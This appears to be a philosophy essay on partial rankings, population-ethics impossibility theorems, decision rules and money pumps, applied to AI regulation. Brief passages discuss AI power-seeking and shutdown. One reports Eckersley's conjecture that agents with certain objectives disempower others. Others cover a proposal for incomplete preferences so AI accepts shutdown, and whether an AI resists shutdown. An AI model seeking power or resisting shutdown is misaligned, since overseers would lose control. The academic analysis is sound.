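Suppose there are n criteria, the options' scores are random and independent, and there are no ties. Each of two options has a (1/2)ⁿ chance of beating the other on every criterion, so the probability that dominance ranks the pair is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ. This is 1/4 for three criteria and 1/512 for ten. Twenty policies form 190 pairs, so with ten criteria the expected number of ranked pairs is about 0.37. Dominance will therefore usually rank no pairs, leaving every policy maximal.

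Real criteria are not independent. Adding a criterion that always agrees with an existing one leaves no further pairs unranked, but when criteria tend to conflict, dominance ranks fewer pairs than the formula predicts. In the four-policy example, dominance ranks one pair in six rather than one in four because the order on safety is nearly the reverse of the order on benefit. Pareto dominance has the same problem on a larger scale, because a single person who prefers the other option can leave a pair unranked. Dominance alone is therefore unlikely to settle many questions about AI policy. In the example, most of the ranking came from the agreement about weights.

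### Principles that contradict each other

In the policy example, each standard was consistent, and the gaps came from disagreement between standards. But a single person may hold principles that contradict each other, and then no complete ranking can satisfy them all. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues that this is a reason not to give utility functions to AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives. The argument covers autonomous weapons, software that helps courts assess risk, systems that allocate doctors' time, and more open-ended AI. All of these systems need to compare outcomes for groups of people, so the impossibility theorems of population ethics apply to them.

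Eckersley considered several ways to avoid the contradiction. An AI could learn its objective from human feedback, but if it learns a utility function, the contradiction remains, because people's choices between pairs will reflect it. A designer could trade total welfare off against average welfare at a fixed rate, but a rate that seemed sensible for today's population might fail in a much larger one, where the total would far outweigh the average. Or we could accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as some philosophers do, though Eckersley thought it irresponsible to build one into an AI while there was so little agreement about which to accept. He proposed putting the uncertainty into the objective, either as a partial ranking or as probabilities over complete rankings.

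Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox is the simplest case to try this on. Imagine three populations:

- A has 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 100.
- A+ has the same 10 billion people at 100, and another 10 billion at 50, whose lives are well worth living.
- B has 20 billion people, each at 80.

A+ does not seem worse than A, since it only adds good lives and harms nobody. B seems better than A+, because it has more total welfare and shares it equally. But many people think B is worse than A, because everyone's quality of life is lower and because repeating the two steps eventually leads to the repugnant conclusion. These three judgments are inconsistent, because if A is better than B and B is better than A+, then A+ is worse than A.

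We can restore consistency by ranking B above A+ and leaving A unranked against both. The intersection method gives this ranking if our two standards are total and average welfare. The totals for A, A+ and B are 1,000, 1,500 and 1,600 billion, and the averages are 100, 75 and 80. B is higher than A+ on both standards, but A has a lower total and a higher average than either. We keep the first two judgments without having to say that B is better than A.

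The drawback is that we can no longer say B is worse than A. That may seem minor when everyone in B has a welfare of 80, but the same reasoning applies to more extreme cases. Suppose we add 1,000 billion people at 1 instead of 10 billion at 50, and compare the result with a population Z of the same size in which everyone is at 2. Z is higher in total and on average, and perfectly equal, so it is better than the unequal population. If A were also better than Z, A would be better than the unequal population, which would mean that adding good lives had made things worse. So anyone who keeps the first two judgments must also give up the claim that 10 billion excellent lives are better than about a trillion lives barely worth living.

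### Eckersley's two theorems

The first theorem generalizes this pattern. Many impossibility proofs describe a cycle of possible worlds, in which one principle requires the second world to be at least as good as the first, another requires the third to be at least as good as the second, and so on until the last principle requires the first world to be at least as good as the final one. At least one of these steps is a strict improvement. Eckersley shows that leaving just one pair unranked never removes the contradiction, because transitivity links the remaining steps and ranks the missing pair, so at least two steps must be given up. In the mere addition case these are the steps between A and A+ and between B and A. We gave up only one judgment because the first said merely that A+ was not worse than A, which is true if they are unranked. Someone who believed that A+ was at least as good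 as A would have to give up two.

A single circle needs at least two gaps. The principles apply to populations of every size, so there are infinitely many circles, and each needs its own gaps.

The second theorem uses probabilities. An AI might be 70% confident that one world is better than another and 30% confident that it is worse. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the n principles in a circle, so the probabilities of violating each one must add up to at least 1, and at least one must be 1/n or more. In the mere addition case, the AI must give at least one of the three judgments a probability of 1/3 or more of being wrong.

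The AI can reach this bound by giving equal probability to three rankings, which from worst to best are A, A+, B; A+, B, A; and B, A, A+. Each judgment holds in two of the three rankings, so the AI is two-thirds confident in each. But if it always acts on the more probable side of a comparison, it will choose A+ over A, B over A+, and A over B. This is the original circle, so assigning probabilities removes the contradiction only if the AI also has a rule for acting on them that avoids the circle.

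The two kinds of uncertainty also fit different views about gaps in a ranking. Probabilities make sense if a correct complete ranking exists but we haven't identified it, which is the ignorance reading described earlier. A partial ranking can represent someone torn between objectives that have no correct trade-off. Eckersley thought designers often misread such people by treating "I can't say which is better" as missing information or near-equality.

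He ended with two conjectures about powerful AI. The first is that an agent certain of its open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others. The second is that an agent with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He proved neither, and the intersection method gives some reason to doubt the second. The method keeps any ranking that all the standards share, and more control over resources is useful for almost any goal. A hundred standards might differ on what to do with the world and still all favor putting the AI in charge of it. The second conjecture could still hold if people who compete for resources count as threatening a wide range of objectives, but the exception would then cover most of the cases that worry people.

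### Which theorems need completeness

Leaving pairs of outcomes unranked avoids some impossibility theorems but not others. Eckersley's first example is from *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000), which proved that no complete ranking based only on welfare can satisfy three plausible conditions and also avoid three unwelcome conclusions, including the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius acknowledged that the proof fails without completeness. One step assumes that if we avoid the repugnant conclusion, some population with excellent lives must be at least as good as every population with lives barely worth living. In a partial ranking, that population might instead be unranked against some of them.

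Arrhenius doubted that this escape would satisfy anyone. If only welfare matters, and we can compare one person's welfare with another's, it is unclear why we couldn't rank a population with excellent lives against one with drab lives. Denying that we can compare people's welfare would create gaps almost everywhere in the ranking. Other values, such as liberty, might also create gaps, but then we can restate the theorem for populations that are equal in those values. Total and average welfare suggest an answer, since both depend only on welfare and they disagree about just these cases. But their disagreement explains a gap in the truth about value only if neither standard is uniquely correct.

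The theorems that survive tend to require positive verdicts. A ranking that leaves every pair unranked never implies the repugnant conclusion, because it never implies that anything is better than anything else. It does fail a condition that some population must be at least as good as another. The second theorem that Eckersley used, from a then unpublished book by Arrhenius, has conditions of this kind, and we can check that its proof does not need completeness:

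1. One condition says that some population P with excellent lives is at least as good as any population with lives barely worth living.
2. Make everyone in P slightly better off and add a group of people whose lives are barely worth living. Call the result P+. A second condition says that P+ is not worse than P.
3. Now give everyone in P+ the same welfare, slightly above that of the added group, and call this population Q. A third condition says that if the added group is large enough, Q is at least as good as P+.
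4. Raise everyone in Q a little, to a level that is still barely worth living, and call this R. A fourth condition says that R is better than Q.
5. By the first condition, P is at least as good as R. So P is better than Q, and therefore better than P+, which contradicts the second condition.

Every step uses only the conditions and transitivity. We may leave P and R unranked, but then we have abandoned the first condition.

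Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves a stronger result for rankings that are explicitly "not necessarily complete". It also replaces the ban on the repugnant conclusion with a condition that even people who accept that conclusion may want to keep. Roughly, the five conditions are:

- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
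- Giving enough people excellent lives, in place of lives barely worth living, can make up for a slight loss to one other person.
- A slight loss to one of the best-off people can be made up for by gains to enough of the worst-off.
- There is some number of people with bad lives such that adding any number of people with good lives is at least as good as adding them.
- Adding some population with excellent lives is at least as good as adding certain people who suffer terribly together with any number whose lives are barely worth living.

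No transitive ranking satisfies all five conditions, however many pairs of outcomes it leaves unranked, so anyone who finds all five obvious has to accept falling short of at least one. Partial rankings can still help, because a ranking can omit the verdict a condition requires without giving the opposite one, which Eckersley called "uncertain satisfaction". It seems better to leave adding excellent lives and adding terrible suffering unranked than to rank adding the excellent lives as worse.

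Dropping completeness also does not always remove the impossibility. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) gives another impossibility proof that holds even for partial rankings. (The sadistic conclusion is that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones.) The paper then drops a condition about adding people with zero welfare and constructs a complete ranking that avoids both conclusions and satisfies several standard axioms of population economics.

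Another assumption is that we can get from any level of welfare to any other in a finite number of slight steps. According to Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, all of Arrhenius's theorems depend on it. Without it, a theory that gives some goods absolute priority over others can satisfy every condition. Thornley then proves a version of the impossibility for risky prospects that does not need the assumption. So rejecting the assumption may not avoid the impossibility once we consider the chances of outcomes as well as the outcomes.

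### Where to put the gaps

If we leave pairs unranked, we have to choose which ones. In the mere addition case, we left A unranked against both A+ and B. Late in his life, Parfit preferred to leave A+ and B unranked against each other. Arrhenius recounts in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* (2022) that Parfit thought some things are only imprecisely comparable, an idea similar to Chang's parity. B is more equal than A+, but the best things in people's lives are slightly worse in B, and Parfit suggested that this conflict of values might make the two populations "imprecisely equally good". We could then say that A+ is better than A, at least if the original people also gain a little, and still say that A is better than Z.

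Parfit admitted that the claim about A+ and B was not plausible in itself. In his version, moving from A+ to B takes the best-off people from 101 to 99 and the others from 95 to 99. Arrhenius replies that if the best things in life get slightly worse for some people, they may get better for others, so it is hard to see a conflict of values. The best things might even be the same in both populations, and the only difference might be that pain is shared more equally in B.

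Parfit's position has a further problem if we take one big step instead of many small ones. We could slightly improve the lives of the people in A, add a trillion people at a welfare of 1, and compare this unequal population with Z, in which everyone is at 2. If the unequal population is better than A, and A is better than Z, then the unequal population is better than Z. Parfit's position therefore requires us to judge the unequal population definitely better, which means that doubling the welfare of a trillion people would not make up for the losses of the 10 billion at the top.

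Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz refined Parfit's proposal in 2022 by allowing gaps to come in degrees. They consider all the preference orderings a reasonable person might have. If all of them rank x above y, x is better, as in the intersection method. If nearly all do, x is "almost better". Each step towards the repugnant conclusion might be almost better than the last, which would explain why people mistake it for an improvement.

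Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, object that gaps of this kind lead to others. Suppose we refuse to say that A+ is better than A, even when the original members gain, because a reasonable person might care a great deal about inequality. We can illustrate their objection with three other populations. Small has 10 people at a welfare of 50, Equal has 20 people at 60, and Unequal has 10 people at 70 and 10 at 90. If inequality matters that much, we can't say that Unequal is better than Small. But Equal is surely at least as good as Small, since it has more people, they are all better off, and there is no inequality. If Unequal were better than Equal, it would therefore be better than Small too. So we can't say that Unequal is better than Equal, even though everyone in Unequal is better off than everyone in Equal.

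This seems a serious problem for gaps that rest on inequality. Gaps that come from hesitation between total and average welfare avoid it, because Unequal beats both Small and Equal on both standards. Arrhenius and Stefánsson would not let Hájek and Rabinowicz use this defence, since average welfare can block the argument for the repugnant conclusion without any gaps. That is a fair reply to someone who claims to solve the paradox with gaps, but it doesn't apply to someone who makes no such claim and simply cannot choose between the two standards.

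But total and average welfare leave other gaps that are hard to accept. In an example from Arrhenius's 2000 paper, one person has a welfare of 100, and we can add either two people at 1 or one person at −1. Adding the two people gives a higher total (102 against 99) but a lower average (34 against 49.5). So the intersection of the two standards does not rank creating two people whose lives are worth living above creating one whose life is not.

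Other theories subtract a constant from each person's welfare before adding up, so that a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above the constant. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates*, a 2022 paper by Elliott Thornley, examines versions that use a range of constants and count one population as at least as good as another only if it is at least as good under every constant in the range. This is the intersection method again. Suppose the range runs from −10 to 10, and we add a person with a welfare of 0, whose life contains nothing good or bad. Depending on the constant, this changes the value of the world by anything from −10 to 10. If somebody else gains 5 at the same time, the overall change is between −5 and 15, so we cannot call it an improvement, and for the same reason we could not call it a loss if they lost 5 instead. Adding a thousand people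 with a welfare of 0 would prevent us from calling even a gain of 9,999 an improvement. Broome calls gaps "greedy" when they spread like this beyond the cases that made them plausible.

Theories of this type are also easy to confuse with one another. *The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2025) shows that some equivalences earlier writers had assumed between theories based on such intervals do not hold in general.

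Thornley proposes that the imprecision lies in the rates at which we trade one good against another, one bad against another, and goods against bads. This resembles the four-policy example, where we allowed a range of weights on safety, benefit and correction. A blank life contains no goods or bads to trade, so it cannot cancel out anyone else's gain or loss.

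## Choosing between options that are not ranked

A partial ranking may leave several options in contention, as it left Slow and Staged in the four-policy example, and the government still has to choose one. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) point out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that orthodox decision theory counts anyone with incomplete preferences as irrational and so has no advice for them. Refusing to choose can be worse than choosing any of the remaining options. In an old story that Amartya Sen uses, a donkey starves because it cannot decide which of two haystacks is better.

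### Two rules

Sen's solution is to choose any maximal option, meaning one to which no other available option is preferred. This is less demanding than choosing a best option, which has to be at least as good as every other. If the donkey cannot rank the haystacks, neither is best, but both are maximal. Starving is not maximal, because the donkey prefers either haystack to it.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule in 1974. On his rule we may choose an option only if it is best on at least one admissible standard, and weighted averages of admissible standards count as admissible too. (He called this E-admissibility, with E for "expectation", because the standards in his main application were expected values under different probabilities.)

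The two rules come apart when one option is a weak compromise. Suppose there are two standards, and three options with these scores:

| Option | First standard | Second standard |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

All three are maximal. Neither A nor B beats C, because A does worse than C on the second standard and B does worse on the first. But C is never best. If the first standard has weight w, A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w) and C scores 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so either A or B scores at least 5. Levi's rule therefore permits A and B but not C.

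In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003) give an example with the same structure, in which the uncertainty is about probabilities. They add a third rule, which is to choose the option with the highest worst-case expected value. This rule permits only the compromise, whereas one of the other two rules permits all three options and the other permits only the two extremes. Levi also used the worst case, but only to choose among options that had already passed his first test.

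Levi's rule also differs from maximality because we cannot apply it by comparing options two at a time, as Levi emphasizes in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*. If only A and C are available, C is best whenever w is below 0.4. If only B and C are available, C is best whenever w is above 0.6. The rule excludes C only when all three options are available.

The argument for Levi's rule is that C would be the wrong choice however we settled the conflict between the standards. Also, if A and B are ways of handling many cases, we can use each in half of them and score 5 on both standards, which beats C outright. Schervish and colleagues cite a theorem by Peter Walley which implies that the two rules agree whenever we can mix options freely and the set of admissible weightings includes its limits. The disagreement is therefore about decisions we cannot divide up. A coin toss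 between A and B scores 5 on average on each standard, but the outcome still scores 0 on one of them, so someone who badly wants to avoid a 0 has a reason to choose C. Levi could answer that avoiding a 0 is a further value, which belongs among the standards.

His rule needs more information than maximality does. If the scores mean only that C comes between A and B on each standard, we could write 6 instead of 4, and then C would be best at equal weights. The rule must also use weighted averages. If C scored 9 on both standards, it would still not be best on either alone, and it would be absurd to forbid it for that reason.

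The right rule may depend on why there is a gap in the ranking. If the gap exists because "better" is vague, then each precise meaning of the word makes either A or B better than C. C is therefore definitely not the best option, even though neither A nor B is definitely better than it. This favours Levi's rule. If the gap is real, and no rate of exchange between the two standards could be correct, it is unclear why the averages should matter, and maximality seems more natural. The choice of rule doesn't affect the government's decision yet, since Slow and Staged are each best at some permitted weighting.

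### A money pump for incomplete preferences

Both rules allow us to choose arbitrarily between two unranked options, and a series of arbitrary choices can lead to a loss. Patricia could not rank life as an artist against life as a banker, even when the artist's life came with an extra $1,000. Suppose she starts with the artist's life and the extra $1,000, swaps it for the banker's life, and then swaps that for the artist's life without the $1,000. Neither swap gives her something worse than what she gives up, but she ends up with something worse than she started with.

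This is a simple money pump, which is a series of trades that leaves someone paying for what they could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses such cases to argue that incomplete preferences are irrational. He does not rely on the simple version, because nothing forces Patricia to make the second swap. She might stay a banker, and then whoever offered the trades has merely exchanged one job for another. He therefore constructs a series in which every step is compulsory for a rational person with a gap in their preferences. The argument has ten premises:

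1. A gap between two options survives some slight worsening of one of them. (Gustafsson treats this as part of what distinguishes a gap from indifference.)
2. If a gap survives a slight worsening of one option, it also survives a slight worsening of the other.
3. It is irrational to pay for something you could have kept for free, if you knew in advance what choices you would face.
4. In particular, it is irrational to make both of Patricia's swaps if you knew about them in advance.
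5. If a series of choices is irrational, and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices is irrational.
6. Whether a choice is rational depends only on what is still possible, not on options that are already gone.
7. Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the person in fact goes on to choose.
8. Rational people predict their own later choices and take them into account, at least as long as they have not yet chosen irrationally.
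9. The series of offers described below could happen.
10. If certain preferences would force an otherwise rational person into irrationality in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational.

Premises 4 to 7 imply a rule of precaution. If Patricia makes both swaps, at least one of them is irrational. It must be the first, because by the second she is only choosing between two unranked options. By premise 7, the first swap is irrational even if she would have stayed a banker. In general, we should not give up an option for a later choice that might leave us with a worse version of it and could not leave us with anything better.

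Precaution protects Patricia from the simple pump but not from the next one. She is an artist and knows she will receive these four offers in order. Accepting any of them ends the series, and if she refuses all four, she stays an artist for free.

1. Pay $100 and stay an artist.
2. Pay $200 and stay an artist.
3. Become a banker.
4. Pay $100 and become a banker.

We can work backwards from the last offer, which she may accept or refuse because the two lives are unranked. Refusing the third offer might therefore leave her a banker who is $100 poorer, which is worse than accepting, and could not lead to anything better, so precaution requires her to accept. At the second offer, she in effect chooses between being an artist who has paid $200 and being a banker, and may choose either. Refusing the first offer might leave her an artist who has paid $200 instead of $100, and again could not lead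 to anything better, so she accepts and pays $100 for a life she could have kept for nothing. If small sums never make one life better than the other, an exploiter can extend the series so that she pays a great deal more.

### Remembering what we turned down

The main reply is that Patricia can follow the rule of never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down. In the simple pump, she may swap the better-paid artist's life for the banker's, but she will then refuse the lower-paid artist's life. In the series of four offers, if she has refused to become a banker for free, she will not pay $100 to become one. She knows this from the start, so she knows that refusing every offer will leave her an artist at no cost, and she has no reason to pay.

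The rule conflicts with premise 6 because it makes her choice depend on options she no longer has. *There are no coherence theorems* stresses that the conclusions of money-pump arguments rest on substantive assumptions and so are not theorems. One can reject the conclusion by rejecting an assumption.

Gustafsson defends the premise. By the fourth offer, Patricia can no longer become a banker for free, and he regards her earlier refusal of that option as a sunk cost. He also considers the policy of sticking to a plan unless one prefers to depart from it. He accepts that this policy never makes anyone choose against their preferences, and that it would block his argument if rationality required it. But he can't see why it would be irrational to depart from a plan when one does not prefer to follow it.

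He may be right. But it may be enough that Patricia is allowed to follow the rule and knows that she will. Gustafsson thinks precaution would still apply, because its derivation does not depend on what she expects to choose. This is hard to accept, since Patricia would be paying $100 to avoid a risk that she knows does not exist. That seems to us to count more against the premises than against having gaps, although people who have gaps and do not habitually follow such a rule still face the risk.

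The rule also never requires Patricia to refuse something she prefers to what she has, whereas similar replies to other money pumps do require this. In Gustafsson's first example, an academic prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant one at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. A dean charges him $20 for each swap and returns him to his original contract $60 poorer. To stop this, he has to refuse a contract that he prefers to the one he holds.

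*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turned this reply into a formal result. The paper defends a proposal to give AI agents incomplete preferences so that they accept being shut down, but the result is about choice in general. Under its rule for choosing plans, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers at each point the plans that are acceptable among those still available, and drops any that was worse than another such plan at an earlier point. It may follow any plan that is left. The definition of "acceptable" comes from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015), whose rule removes every option that is worse than another, and then every option that is exactly as good as one already removed. When preferences are transitive, as in a partial ranking, Bradley's rule is the same as maximality.

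Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force or even permit it to take a sure loss. He proves that agents who follow his rule are invulnerable when they know what choices are coming. If chance is involved, the result still holds for agents who look ahead, pick an acceptable plan and reconsider it at each step, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it. For agents who work backwards from their own predicted choices, the result holds without that condition. Petersen shows that these agents need the extra clause about earlier plans, since working backwards with Bradley's rule alone does not guarantee invulnerability.

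The rule needs to cover plans, not just options. Suppose Patricia gives up a better-paid artist's job to become a banker, and then the bank unexpectedly fails. She can now take a lower-paid artist's job or be unemployed. The simple rule would forbid the job because it is worse than the one she turned down, but she would be foolish to refuse it. She ended up worse off through bad luck rather than bad planning, since her plan to become a banker and go back to art if the bank failed need not have been worse than any other plan she had.

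### Objections to the rule

One objection is that choice now depends on history. Suppose a second banker has the same preferences as Patricia but has never been an artist, and someone offers both of them the lower-paid artist's life. He may accept and she may not, although their options and values are the same. This looks odd if we expect preferences alone to explain a choice, but preferences cannot settle a choice between unranked options. Something else has to, and Patricia's history seems at least as good a tiebreaker as a coin toss. A more practical problem is that she has to remember what she turned down. If her ranking is transitive, the list can be short. She needs to keep only the refused options that are not worse than another refused option, because anything worse than an option she drops is also worse than one she keeps.

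Another objection is that the agent ends up acting as if it had complete preferences. Once Patricia has left the better-paid artist's life and refuses the lower-paid one, she behaves just like someone who thinks banking is better than art. Petersen, in a passage written with Eric Chen, replies by distinguishing what an agent does from what it was allowed to do. If a mule cannot rank hay against water and sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this does not show that it preferred hay, because it might go to the water next time.

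In a comment on the article, John Wentworth replied that this only moves the problem to the start, when the agent picks a plan. From then on, he argued, the agent acts as if its preferences were complete, and for some questions, such as whether an AI will resist being shut down, only its behavior matters. This seems right for a single series of choices, since we can describe any consistent series as the pursuit of some complete ranking. It is less convincing for an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of choice, because no single strict ranking would explain why it sometimes takes one option and sometimes the other.

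Unforeseen options are a harder case. Suppose Patricia became a banker expecting no further offers, and is then offered the lower-paid artist's life. The rule makes her refuse, so in practice it has filled a gap in her preferences. Petersen proves that this effect is limited. If the options sort into classes, so that we can compare any two options within a class but none across classes, the number of options left open to arbitrary choice will always be at least the number of classes. If the classes are art, banking and law, the best life in each would stay open however many unforeseen offers she received.

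But preferences often don't sort in this way. Slow and Staged are unranked against each other, yet both are better than Closed, so they can't be put in different classes or in the same one. Petersen's bound therefore doesn't apply to the four policies. Under a weaker result of his that does apply, the agent can still choose any of the available options if they are all unranked against one another and none is worse than any option that has come up before.

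### Whether it pays to fill the gaps

The most important objection for institutions seems to be that people who leave some options unranked may be missing gains. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with incomplete preferences does better by its own preferences if it commits to a more complete ranking. This reversed Wentworth's position from four years earlier.

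In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. John's utilities are 3 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 1 for anchovy. David's are 3 for anchovy, 2 for pepperoni and 1 for mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but anchovy is unranked against either because the two disagree about it, so one of them will veto any swap to or from anchovy.

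These vetoes can leave both of them worse off. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and could swap it for anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and could swap it for pepperoni. With the vetoes they never swap, and on average John gets 1.5 and David gets 2. If they sign a contract in which John stops vetoing the first swap and David stops vetoing the second, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, so John averages 2 and David averages 2.5. The pair now act as if they ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, which is a complete ranking of the three.

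If the second kind of opportunity is three times as common as the first, the same contract lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, and he won't sign it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having John and David draw lots when they sign, so that David gives up his veto with a probability of only one third. They then have anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom a quarter of the time. John's average rises from 1.25 to 1.5 and David's from 2.5 to 2.75. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is available whenever one option is better than another and a third is unranked against both.

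They list several problems themselves. John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They also have to agree on how often each opportunity will arise, and they may need to revise the contract as they learn more. A further difficulty is that the loss comes from the vetoes, which make John and David keep what they have when the alternative is unranked against it. If they knew that an offer of anchovy would be followed by an offer of pepperoni, they could accept both and end up with pepperoni, which they both prefer to mushroom, without deciding whether anchovy is better than mushroom. Petersen's rule requires this kind of planning, since it excludes from the start any plan that is worse than another.

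In the uncertain case, the difference between planning and filling a gap is smaller. Before they know which pizza they will have, refusing every swap is worse for both of them than accepting every swap, so a good planner would not refuse them all. But they could agree to accept only the first swap, which favours David, or only the second, which favours John. They therefore have a reason to coordinate their choices, but the argument leaves open which ranking those choices should resemble. Comparing these plans also requires comparing averages, which takes more than a ranking of pizzas. If they do sign the contract, the ranking they adopt depends on which offers they expect and on how the lots fall, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the correct one or to conclude that they have discovered that anchovy is better than mushroom.

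Gossner and Kuzmics, in *Preferences under Ignorance*, give a different reason to fill gaps in a ranking. They consider someone who makes many choices before learning what any of the options is worth, and who can then take an outside option. This person does best by choosing as if they had strict preferences over everything, presumably because consistent choices are a bigger gamble and the outside option limits the damage if they turn out badly. The result is relevant to gaps that come from ignorance, but it is less reassuring for AI policy, where there may be no outside option by the time we learn that we chose badly.

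### A body that decides over many years

A government that regulates AI could easily make Patricia's two swaps. Suppose it starts with Slow, and a later administration switches to Staged, which is unranked against Slow. A third administration goes back to Slow, but most of the experienced inspectors have left, so the policy now scores 7.8 for safety instead of 8. Its weighted averages are now 6.4, 5.2 and 6.2, against 6.25, 6.5 and 6.25 for Staged, so the two are still unranked and the return is permissible. But the restored policy is worse than the original at every permitted weighting. Each administration can defend its own decision, and perhaps nobody involved in the first decision is still there to notice the loss.

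Such a body would need to write down the options it rejects or gives up, and compare each new proposal with that list as well as with the current policy. The record should include the scores and the reasons for them, because an old verdict may rest on evidence that has since changed. Turnover is less of a problem than it may seem, because the restored version of Slow is worse on safety and no better on anything else. New members who accept the criteria will therefore agree that it is worse, whatever weights they prefer.

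New members might still ask why they should care about a policy that their predecessors gave up and that nobody can now bring back. This is Gustafsson's sunk-cost argument, and it is stronger for a committee than for Patricia, because the new members really are different people from their predecessors. The best answer is that members who expect their successors to ignore the record can't safely move from Slow to Staged, because the next move may be to a worse version of Slow. They might even make concessions to entrench a policy that they could otherwise have kept without any, much as Patricia pays $100 to end the series of offers. Gustafsson's argument may be a better guide to institutions that cannot trust their own future decisions than to individuals who can.

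A body could avoid the loss without keeping records if it changed policy only when the new policy was better than the current one. But then it would be in the same position as John and David with their vetoes. If the government has the weakened version of Slow, and can rebuild the inspectorate only by spending a few years under Staged, it would never make the switch. A move between unranked policies can be worth making as part of a plan that leads to a better one, and the record should include the plan so that later members know which step they are on.

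Factions on the body could also trade vetoes. Those who care most about safety might accept faster approval of low-risk systems in return for stricter testing of dangerous ones. For this to work, both sides need similar expectations about which decisions will come up. The side that gains later also needs some assurance that the others, or their replacements, will keep the bargain, so simultaneous exchanges are safer.

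Levi's rule is useful when a committee is drawn to a compromise like C, which nobody much dislikes. Members can ask its supporters which permitted weighting would make C the best option. If none would, the committee should check whether it can combine the extremes, for instance by applying one policy to some kinds of AI system and the other to the rest. If it can't, because the decision is single and irreversible, it may still reasonably choose C to avoid scoring zero on either standard.

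## Ranking gambles when their outcomes are only partly ranked

An AI policy makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely but rarely guarantees one, so choosing a policy usually means choosing a gamble. If every outcome has a utility, the standard way to rank gambles is to multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results. A partial ranking of outcomes may not supply utilities, in which case we need another way to use it to rank gambles.

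Sometimes the order of the outcomes is enough. Suppose the possible outcomes, from worst to best, are catastrophe, muddling through and flourishing. One policy gives them probabilities of 5%, 45% and 50%, and another gives them 10%, 45% and 45%. The first policy has a 95% chance of at least muddling through, against 90%, and a 50% chance of flourishing, against 45%. It is therefore better however much flourishing is worth. This is stochastic dominance: one gamble gives at least as high a chance as another of reaching every level of outcome, and a higher chance for some level. (It does require probabilities, which for AI we often lack.)

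We can also compare gambles state by state, where a state is whatever settles the result, such as how a coin lands. If the ranking of outcomes is complete, this method never conflicts with stochastic dominance. A gamble that is not worse in any state is then at least as good in every state, so it has at least as high a chance of reaching each level, and the other gamble cannot stochastically dominate it. But in a partial ranking, an outcome can be neither worse than another nor at least as good, so the two methods may conflict.

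### Opaque sweetening

The philosopher Caspar Hare described the best-known conflict in "Take the Sugar" (2010). We can restate it with Patricia, who cannot rank life as an artist against life as a banker, even if one of them comes with an extra $1,000. She has to choose between two gambles on a fair coin:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | artist | banker |
| Sweetened | banker + $1,000 | artist + $1,000 |

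Both gambles give Patricia an even chance of each career, and the sweetened one adds $1,000 whichever career she gets. The sweetened gamble has a 50% chance of giving her a life at least as good as being an artist with the extra $1,000, while the plain gamble has no chance of doing so. For every other possible outcome, the sweetened gamble is at least as likely as the plain one to give her a life at least that good. It therefore stochastically dominates the plain gamble, and if rationality requires us to follow stochastic dominance, Patricia must prefer it.

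But if the coin lands heads, the plain gamble would make her an artist and the sweetened one a better-paid banker, and she has no preference between those lives. If it lands tails, the plain gamble would make her a banker and the sweetened one a better-paid artist, and again she has no preference. So she knows in advance that the sweetened gamble will not give her a life she prefers to the one the plain gamble would have given her. She could refuse the sweetened gamble under a principle that Francis and Gustafsson (2025) call Statewise Maximality in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Roughly, the principle is that we need not prefer a gamble if there is no state in which we prefer its outcome.

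Philosophers call the case "opaque sweetening" because Patricia can see that there is extra money but not which career comes with it.

### The case for refusing

Miriam Schoenfield defended refusal in 2014. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) quotes her objection to requirements that "transcend what we actually care about: the achievement of value". Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield have defended a similar principle. Francis and Gustafsson find two arguments behind this position and reject both.

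One argument is that Patricia should defer to a better-informed version of herself. She already knows that she would not prefer the sweetened gamble if she knew how the coin had landed. But we cannot defer to our informed selves about everything. Suppose one gamble pays her $1,000 on heads and another pays her $1,000 on tails. Her informed self will certainly prefer one of them, but she should be indifferent now.

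Deferring only on questions that settle what to choose does not help. Suppose an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, and each bet risks more than it can win. Her informed self, knowing how the coin lands, would certainly prefer one of the bets to not betting, but she should not bet. Defenders of refusal need to explain why she may defer about a lack of preference but not in these other cases.

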